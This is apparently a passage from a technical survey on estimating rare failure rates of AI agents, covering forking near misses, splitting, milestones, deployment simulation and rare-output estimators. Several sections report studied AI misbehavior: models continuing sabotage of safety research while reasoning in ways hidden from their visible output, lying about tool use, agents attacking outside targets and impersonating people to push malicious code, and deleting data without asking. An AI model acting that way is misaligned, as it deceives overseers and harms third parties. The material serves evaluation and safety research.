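Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a rollout fails if the agent sends money to the wrong supplier. The near miss is a draft payment that names the wrong supplier, which the agent usually notices and corrects. In 2,000 ordinary rollouts, 4 produce such a draft. The evaluator saves each of the 4 when the draft appears and forks it 250 times, and 50 of the 1,000 continuations send the money. The estimate is

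$$\frac{4}{2{,}000} \times \frac{50}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

plus any failures that bypass the draft.

If the four states are equally dangerous, the conditional rate estimated from the 50 failures has a relative error of about 14%. The other factor in the product is estimated from only four events. The 95% confidence interval for their expected count is 1.1 to 10.2, so the product could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 in 10,000. Making 10,000 forks instead of 1,000 would reduce the product's relative error only from 52% to 50%. Starting 8,000 rollouts instead of 2,000, with the same 1,000 forks, would reduce it to about 29%.

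The uncertainty is greater if some states are more dangerous than others. If all 50 failures came from one draft, in which the two suppliers had nearly identical names, and the other three drafts never led to a payment, the estimate is still 1 in 10,000. But it now depends on a single rollout having reached that kind of draft, and the 95% range widens to between 0.03 and 5.6 in 10,000. More forks from the same four states would confirm that one of them is dangerous without showing how often such states occur. Multilevel splitting has the same problem at every level. An evaluator should therefore report the failures from each state separately.

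Failures that bypass the near miss are harder to bound. For example, the agent might draft a payment to the right supplier after saving the wrong bank details for it. If none of the 2,000 rollouts failed in this way, the 95% upper bound on such failures is 3 in 2,000, which is 15 times the estimate for failures that pass through the near miss. Forking can't lower that bound, because every fork starts from a near miss.

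### Choosing the starting states

The product is correct only if the forked states are a fair sample of the near misses that the agent itself reaches. Suppose 2,000 rollouts produce 40 near misses, of which 36 are mild and lead to failure 1% of the time, and 4 are severe and lead to failure 20% of the time. An evaluator who forks four of each and averages the results gets a conditional rate of 10.5%. The true average is 2.9%, so the overall estimate is 3.6 times too high. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each kind of state by how often it occurred. This correction isn't possible if someone picked the most alarming transcripts by eye or wrote the starting history by hand, because nobody knows how often ordinary runs produce such states.

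The steps that look worst in a transcript may not be the ones that most reduce an agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues had four language models mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps. At 64 of the 95 steps they tested, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. The steps where it fell most tended to come early, typically 28% of the way through the run, and 81% of them were ordinary reads. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, the comparison could easily miss a small drop, and the study covered common coding failures rather than rare accidents. Still, an evaluator who forks only from moments that look bad in a transcript may start after the outcome is largely settled, or at a mistake that made no difference.

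Selection can also bias an estimate after the forks have run. Suppose an evaluator makes 8 forks from each of 100 states that all have a true failure rate of 5%. The state with the most failures will almost certainly have at least 2 in 8, or 25%. Reporting its observed rate as its true rate would then overstate the risk at least fivefold. Using only new forks from that state to estimate its failure rate would remove the bias.

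Shen and colleagues may have measured a mild case of this. They looked for points in failed runs where starting again seemed clearly more likely to succeed than continuing. The measurements they used to choose these points predicted that 45% of fresh starts would succeed, but 39% of 240 new ones did. They attribute the gap to the selection, although its 95% interval includes zero, ranging from a prediction 15 points too high to one 4 points too low.

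Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restarted 12 models from 129 saved states, each just after an agent had made a real error, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Over 5,760 continuations, the models seldom repaired the damage, and the best completed only 16% of recoveries without help. These rates are conditional on an error having occurred, and Dokme and colleagues state that their dataset doesn't show how often agents make errors. The errors came from ten open-weight models, so most continuations started from another model's history. The researchers also balanced the kinds of error instead of keeping them in their natural proportions.

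The experiment also shows why the failure rule should check for the damage itself. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place. In some, the agent never reversed a duplicate payment. An evaluator of the payments agent who assumed that passing the test meant no failure had occurred would have counted those runs as safe.

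### Continuing another model's sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used restarts to study a failure it has never seen begin naturally. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues (2026) had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, its methods, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. In the first part, the models did each task from the start. Language-model graders flagged a few runs as sabotage, but human reviewers attributed the flags to grading errors, so the study found no unprompted sabotage.

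In the second part, a separate model generated realistic histories in which an agent had begun to sabotage the research. The researchers cut these histories at various points and presented them to the tested models as the models' own earlier work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, it typically reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless.

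These percentages can't be multiplied into an overall rate of sabotage because the first factor, how often a model begins to sabotage its work unprompted, is unknown. No model did so in the unprompted tests. If each scenario counted as one independent run, 297 runs without sabotage would rule out only rates above about 1%.

Even if the first factor were known, multiplying it by 7% would be wrong. Suppose Mythos Preview began sabotage by itself once in a million rollouts. Whatever led it to begin would still be in its context, so it might continue 90% of the time, and using 7% would make the estimate 13 times too low. The 7% is also an average over the histories that the other model wrote and the points where the researchers cut them, so a different mixture would probably give a different average for the same model.

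UK AISI acknowledges that the tested models may never encounter such histories in practice, and that the link between continuing sabotage and starting it is unclear. The rates are most directly relevant to a company where one model takes over another's unfinished work. That company needs to know the conditional probability that the second model continues sabotage the first has begun, and the rates estimate this if the inherited histories resemble those in the test. The rates can also be used to compare models in the same situations, although all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

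### Whether models notice an inserted history

A model may also notice that it didn't write the earlier steps. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using simple preference questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They inserted text supporting the other answer into the model's side of the conversation, let the model continue, and then asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their location, and never disowned text it had written. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

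They separately measured whether the model went along with the inserted text. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual answer while still claiming the insertion as its own. A continuation experiment can therefore be distorted even if the model never reports anything odd. If a model drops a sabotage attempt because the earlier steps don't fit its usual behavior, the measured continuation rate will be lower than for sabotage the model began itself.

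In a test closer to AISI's, models were given histories in which an agent took seriously harmful actions. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied that 88% of the histories were its own. But there was no comparison group, which would have required histories in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved this way, so the model may simply disown bad behavior. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its own successful runs, so a high rate of denial doesn't prove that a model can tell another agent's actions from its own.

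When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue, the models almost never commented on the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Kirk and colleagues also report that awareness of inserted history "remains low across all models" in their study. The two studies used different histories and mostly different models, so they don't necessarily conflict. Low awareness makes the AISI rates more credible, but a model could still return to its normal behavior without mentioning the change.

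Forking an agent's own runs mostly avoids this problem, because the agent wrote the history itself. But the software that reloads a transcript can still introduce clues. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the evaluation software added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags when explaining why it thought the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed the results. An evaluator should therefore compare the exact text the model receives before and after a restore.

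### Milestones and expert help

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used prepared starting states to estimate how likely their models were to complete dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the team divided each task into ordered milestones and ran the agent a few times from a prepared state at the beginning of each one. The product of the success rates is the estimate for the whole task. The rare event here is a success, but the arithmetic is the same for a failure.

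If the agent never passed a milestone, a human expert looked through several of its possible next actions at each step and chose the first that would make progress. The further down the list the expert had to go, the lower the estimated probability that the agent would have succeeded without help.

Højmark and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that both methods reduce variance but introduce bias. For a task with two milestones, each passed 5% of the time, the variance of the milestone method with 100 runs per milestone was 9.5 times lower than that of 100 complete runs. They then tested both methods, mostly with GPT-4o, on ten tasks involving a command line, Python programs and logic or mathematics questions. To check the estimates, they also ran each task 100 times from start to finish. Wherever possible, they started each milestone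 from states the agent had reached itself instead of from a human-written solution.

The results depended on what counted as success. If a complete run had to pass every milestone in the planned order, the milestone estimates agreed with the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks. If only the final answer had to be correct, the measured rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were generally too low. The agent had found routes to the answer that skipped milestones or took them in a different order, which are the bypassing runs in the identity above. These are three of the tasks:

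| Task | Complete runs with every milestone in order | Complete runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Expert-assisted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | Under 0.1% |

In a safety test, an estimate that is too low is the dangerous error. On the agent-script task, an evaluator would have reported that the success rate was almost certainly below 0.3%, but the agent gave the right answer in 3 of 100 complete runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of 3 or more successes would be less than 1%.

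The same task was the only exception under the stricter rule, but the evidence there is weaker because the measured rate of 1% is a single success in 100 runs. That would happen about a tenth of the time even if the milestone estimate of 0.1% were correct. The estimate also depended heavily on the starting states. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the runs that continued from those solutions did badly. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

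The expert-assisted estimates had little relation to the measured rates. One reason is that every step at least halves the estimate, even if the expert accepts the agent's first suggestion. Adding ten trivial steps to a task, such as printing a greeting, would therefore divide the estimate by at least 1,024 while hardly changing the true success rate.

Testing from prepared states can also miss a cause that several steps share. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor, set once for the whole run, decides whether every attempt succeeds. Suppose this factor is favorable in 1% of runs. If two milestones are tested separately, each from a fresh start, each has a success rate of 1%, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%. But a complete run passes both milestones whenever the factor is favorable, so the true rate is 1%. In the payments example, the hidden factor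 might be an outdated supplier list that causes both the wrong draft and the failure to notice it. Forking the agent's own runs keeps the outdated list in place, whereas a clean state prepared by hand would remove it.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reanalyzed DeepMind's result on a task called "Implement paper", in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. DeepMind had reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial. The reanalysis asked how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. Based on the forty failures, the limit is 185 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures assume that the agent would succeed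 no more often from any state it reached in deployment than from the prepared states, which the tests didn't check.

### Resampling a coding agent's decisions

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, measured how coding agents do more checking than a task requires, such as rerunning a test that has already passed, both at chosen decision points and in complete runs. This extra checking wastes time but seldom affects whether the task succeeds, and it is common enough to count in ordinary runs.

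The researchers took successful runs of a 4-billion-parameter model and found the first unnecessary check in each. They then gave four larger models the history up to that point and sampled each model's next action four times. They also ran the larger models on 48 other tasks from start to finish. In one set of tasks, the instructions stated how much checking to do.

At the small model's decision points in those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol chose an unnecessary check in 0.6% of samples and GLM-5.3 in 27.2%. In complete runs, GPT-6.1 Sol broke the stated limit 2.6% of the time and GLM-5.3 3.4% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the decision points would conclude that GLM-5.3 was about 45 times worse than GPT-6.1 Sol, but their rates in complete runs differed by a factor of 1.3. The ranking also changed, as GLM-5.3 had the highest rate at the decision points but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the limit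 most often in complete runs, at 21.4%.

The discrepancy may come partly from the difference in tasks and partly from the two terms that a conditional rate leaves out. In its own runs, GLM-5.3 may rarely reach the situations that the small model reached. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was higher in complete runs than at the decision points, possibly because a complete run offers many opportunities for an unnecessary check, including some that never arose in the small model's runs.

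The way Luo and colleagues chose the decision points would also bias an estimate for the small model itself. They chose only points where the small model's next action was an unnecessary check, which left out points where it had the same choice and happened to choose well. Multilevel splitting is not valid when restart points are selected by what the agent does next. This selection was harmless for their purpose, which was to find training examples. In 264 of 317 cases, 12 new samples from the same point included at least one acceptable action.

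### No full splitting test on tool-using agents

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run full multilevel splitting on tool-using agents. The closest experiments each leave out part of the procedure. The Weighted Ensemble tests by Liu and colleagues use weights to estimate an overall rate, but for single text responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive levels to the activations of language models with one to four layers. SPROUT, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, branches a coding agent's runs to train the agent, not to estimate how often it fails. Shen and colleagues restarted real coding agents thousands of times, but only from runs that had already failed.

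The number of runs required is feasible. Shen and colleagues ran 15,576 continuations with their main agent. That many runs would allow 10,000 starting rollouts of the payments agent and 5,576 forks. About 20 of the starting rollouts would reach a near miss, and if those states were equally dangerous, the estimate for the draft route would have a relative error of about 23%. Naive Monte Carlo with 15,576 rollouts would produce one or two failures on average and have a relative error of about 80%. This calculation assumes that the evaluator already knows which near miss to look for and that ordinary runs reach it once in 500 attempts. If they reached it only once in 50,000 attempts, the 10,000 starting rollouts would probably produce no near misses to fork.

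## What records of deployed models add

Developers of widely used models have records of far more ordinary runs than any evaluator could repeat. These records can show how often a deployed model misbehaves and provide realistic starting points for new runs.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its records to forecast a new model's behavior. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model checks the responses for known kinds of misbehavior, and the share it flags is the forecast rate. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

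The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviors. These included hateful content, false claims of finished work, and "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

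OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. When a behavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecast had the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

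| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that tripled too, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

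A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would have done about as well overall as the simulation. Across the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error of that assumption also works out to about 1.5. Williams and colleagues had hypothesized that the simulation would do better, but their test did not support this (p = 0.66). However, the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most wants to know about.

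To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. In a faithful simulation, these responses would misbehave as often as the real ones, but the largest errors appeared in this test too. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. At least for chat, then, using an older model's conversations caused less error than restarting conversations imperfectly.

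Comparing the forecast with the measured rate can't reveal errors in the grader. If the grader wrongly flags 5 harmless responses in 100,000, both figures include them, and the agreement looks better than it should.

### The rarest behaviors it can measure

Deployment simulation is naive Monte Carlo from realistic starting points, so it also struggles to measure rare behaviors. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

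A behavior that nobody has thought to track must be more common than a tracked one to be detected. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. If their search detects any behavior that appears at least ten times, as they assume, this result rules out new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000. For rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does, but they haven't yet tried this.

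Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they are a poor substitute for an agent's logs.

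### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's run is harder because the new model may call tools that the old one didn't. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with Codex, the company's coding agent.

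The simulating model had four aids: the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time in which it could run commands, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the conversation so far and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones.

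This is good evidence that typical simulated runs look real, but weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the simulator gives unrealistic responses only when the database agent from earlier sections enters the production account, which happens in 1 run in 500. The judge's score would hardly change, but every deletion made through that account would depend on those responses. The original record also helps less when the new model takes a different path, as it probably would in a rare failure. If the original run included no attempt to delete the database, the simulator has no recorded response to copy.

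OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for every task. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns (about 1 in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (about 1 in 740). If the two sets of turns are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's is 0.31 to 0.70, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

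Test awareness makes Astra's rate harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The judge also mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones only 42.6% of the time. A gap between the two models remained after excluding tasks where either showed test awareness, but such awareness may not always appear in a model's written reasoning.

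Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level. For each model, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000 turns. The rate per task could be higher because a task may contain many turns.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Each query has its own failure probability, $\mu(x)$ in the notation of the first section, and a few queries are much riskier than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use measurements of $\mu$ on perhaps 1,000 queries to predict how high it would be for the riskiest of 90,000.

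They first convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log \mu).$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is a straight line:

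$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. About one query in $n$ should exceed the score at which this share equals $1/n$, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the result back to a probability.

Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log \mu$ by the same factor. If 1 query in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-8}$ and 1 in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$, then $-\log_{10} \mu$ falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases take it to 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should fail about 4 times in 10,000. If the second measurement had been $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the forecast would have been about six times higher.

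The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues calculated the exact probability that a Claude model would respond to each query with one particular harmful text. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

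In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues measured each probability by repeated sampling, counting any response that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, partly because 100 to 500 responses can't give a nonzero estimate below 1 in 500. They also tested power-seeking and similar behavior, but with multiple-choice questions rather than agents that act.

This method extrapolates across queries, whereas splitting estimates the failure probability within one task. An evaluator could combine them by using splitting to estimate $\mu$ for each of 1,000 agent tasks, then extending the line to 100,000 tasks. Errors in the splitting estimates would carry over into the line, and the ten highest estimates would tend to be overestimates.

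Extrapolating the line also assumes that the riskiest tasks in deployment are more extreme versions of the risky tasks in the sample. The misleading configuration file from the first section appears in only one task in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 tasks would probably miss it. The fitted line would then describe only ordinary tasks and would not predict the much higher failure rate on tasks with that file. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and didn't study changes in the kinds of queries users send.

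### Starting a branching estimate from logs

Logs can greatly improve a branching estimate by measuring how often the agent reaches the near miss, which extra forks can't do. In the last section, 2,000 rollouts of the payments agent produced only four drafts that named the wrong supplier. A log of a million runs would contain about 2,000 such drafts, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 2% of its true value.

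The evaluator could then choose 200 of the drafts at random and fork each five times. Even if only one draft in four is dangerous, and the dangerous drafts lead to a payment 20% of the time, the estimate for this route would have a relative error of about 18%. If the same 1,000 forks came from only four drafts, the error would be about 100%.

This works only if the model being tested produced the log, with the same instructions and permissions. If a new model drafted payments to the wrong supplier half as often, the old frequency would make the estimate twice as high as it should be. For a new model, it is safer to take only the tasks from the log and run each from the beginning. The log must also be a fair sample of the use the evaluator cares about. Williams and colleagues could use only conversations from people who allowed it, and their ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts and conversations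 with attached files.

Developers can also check the estimate against logs after release. If the payments agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the next million runs should contain about 100 failures. A count of 300 would show that something was wrong, and the transcripts might reveal a route to failure that the levels missed. At the database agent's rate of 1 in 100,000, a million runs would contain about 10 deletions, but the count could be 4 or 17 by chance. The count also depends on somebody noticing the failures, which is more likely for a deleted database than for a small payment to the wrong supplier.

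A log rarely contains enough to restore the world outside the conversation. For example, it may record that an invoice was unpaid, but the payment system has since changed. OpenAI's coding study included only tasks with recoverable conversations and files. Tasks that depend on live services are harder to recover and may also be more dangerous, so leaving them out could make the estimated failure rate too low.

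An evaluator cannot fork a near miss that never occurred. A log without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the model and uses it covers. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal the risks of a new model's added abilities.

### How much the setting matters

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how hard it is to apply a rate measured in one setting to another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the most serious attempt, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and posed as several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

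The 10 runs are 8% of the 122, but the rate differed widely between models. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None came from the 44 runs with the five other models.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Splitting has to prevent this kind of interference between copies. Because of it, an ordinary confidence interval around 8% would be too narrow.

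The setting also made such actions more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. AISI says it doesn't yet know how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

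AISI later built a simulated test based on such attacks, and OpenAI reports the results for GPT-6 Astra. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for real systems. But with the same model, a change in instructions was enough to lower the rate thirtyfold.

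## Checking estimates against known failure rates

Researchers can't check an estimated failure rate of one in a million with a few thousand more runs, so they test estimators on failures whose rates they already know.

### Where a known rate can come from

The most direct way to get a reference failure rate is by brute force, which means choosing a failure that is only moderately rare, running the target model until it has failed many times, and using the observed rate. As with any naive Monte Carlo estimate, a reference based on $k$ failures has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 50% for four failures, 10% for 100 and 4.5% for 500. Even a perfect estimator would typically seem to be off by about 50% when compared with a reference based on four failures. If the reference is based on 100 failures, an estimator with a relative error of 20% would appear to have an error of 22%,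 which is close enough.

If an agent's rollouts last ten minutes each, collecting 100 failures takes about two years of agent time when 1 rollout in 1,000 fails, and about 1,900 years when 1 in a million fails. Brute force can therefore show that a method works on fairly common failures. The method should also work at 1 in a million only if the rarer failure builds up through similar steps, and brute force can't test that.

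Exact calculation makes it possible to check estimates of much lower rates. Yang and colleagues could verify rates near 1 in a billion because most of their failures were single tokens, whose probability the model computes at every position. With agents, an evaluator can calculate a rate exactly by replacing the model with a script that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A script with the database agent's three invented rates has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. Testing splitting on this script takes seconds and would catch mistakes in the code that divides and adds the weights, but it can't show whether the progress score works on real transcripts.

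Planted failures keep the agent's own behavior in the test. The evaluator makes the failure depend partly on random draws that they control, such as whether a tool's reply leaves out a warning. They then force the draws to come up and measure how often the agent fails. If $d$ is the probability that all the draws come up and $c$ is the failure rate when they do, the planted rate is

$$p = d \times c.$$

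Suppose there are two draws, and the agent fails in 100 of 1,000 rollouts when both are forced, so $c$ is 10%. If each draw normally comes up 1 time in 100, the planted rate is 1 in 100,000. If one comes up 1 time in 200 and the other 1 time in 500, the planted rate is 1 in a million. In either case, the evaluator knows the rate to within about 10% after 1,000 rollouts. The formula holds if the draws are independent of each other and of everything else, and if the failure rule counts only runs in which the agent received both altered replies.

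A method that recovers a planted failure rate of 1 in a million can handle failures with that structure, but it may still miss an equally rare natural failure that arises in another way. If the planted failure depended entirely on a single 1-in-a-million draw at the start of the run, splitting would have no intermediate step to use. To test importance sampling fairly, the evaluator should let the proposal distribution change the draws as well as the agent's actions.

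The language-model studies below rely on brute force or exact calculation rather than planted failures, and they all test text.

### Rare tokens after random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a test that later researchers have reused. A failure meant that the model ranked a particular token first after a random sequence of tokens. The test covered eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and models with one, two or four layers. For each pairing of model and input type, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and usually chose 256 target tokens with observed rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimator could use about 65,000 model calls per target, too few for most targets to appear even once under naive Monte Carlo sampling.

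They compared four estimators:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) measures how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's logit, then samples helpful tokens more often at each position.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) runs a Markov chain that changes one input token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.
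- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates how often the gap would close.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true rate $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight kinds of input:

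| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The constant guess serves as a proxy for naive Monte Carlo. Importance sampling did best, but not very well. An estimate that was 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.48. On the four-layer model, the average loss of MHIS ranged from 0.55 to 2.30 depending on the kind of input, so a good result on one kind is only weak evidence of how well the method works on another.

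QLD improved with more samples but leveled off before it matched importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the shortfall came from QLD's independence assumption, which more sampling cannot correct.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remains more interested in methods like QLD because these methods don't have to find an input that causes the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random.

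The test measures something very different from agent failures. Wu and Hilton point out that a filter could block a single dangerous token, and that the behaviors people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

### How to score an estimate of zero

Both importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the target token, so they returned an estimate of zero, which has infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing each raw estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$ before scoring it, which turns a zero into $b$, a plausible small number. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize the loss.

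*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that choosing the constants requires the true rates, which an evaluator facing a new failure would not have. The paper reuses Wu and Hilton's models, inputs and reference rates but scores the raw estimates with a different loss:

$$\frac{1}{p^{2-\alpha}}\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $\hat p$ is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes low estimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high.

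The paper also tests its own estimator, which applies the adaptive levels and random changes described earlier to the model's final activations instead of its text. The estimator fits a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and draws 2,000 samples from it. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. At each level, the method tries 900 small random changes to each sample.

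These are average losses on two of the three models:

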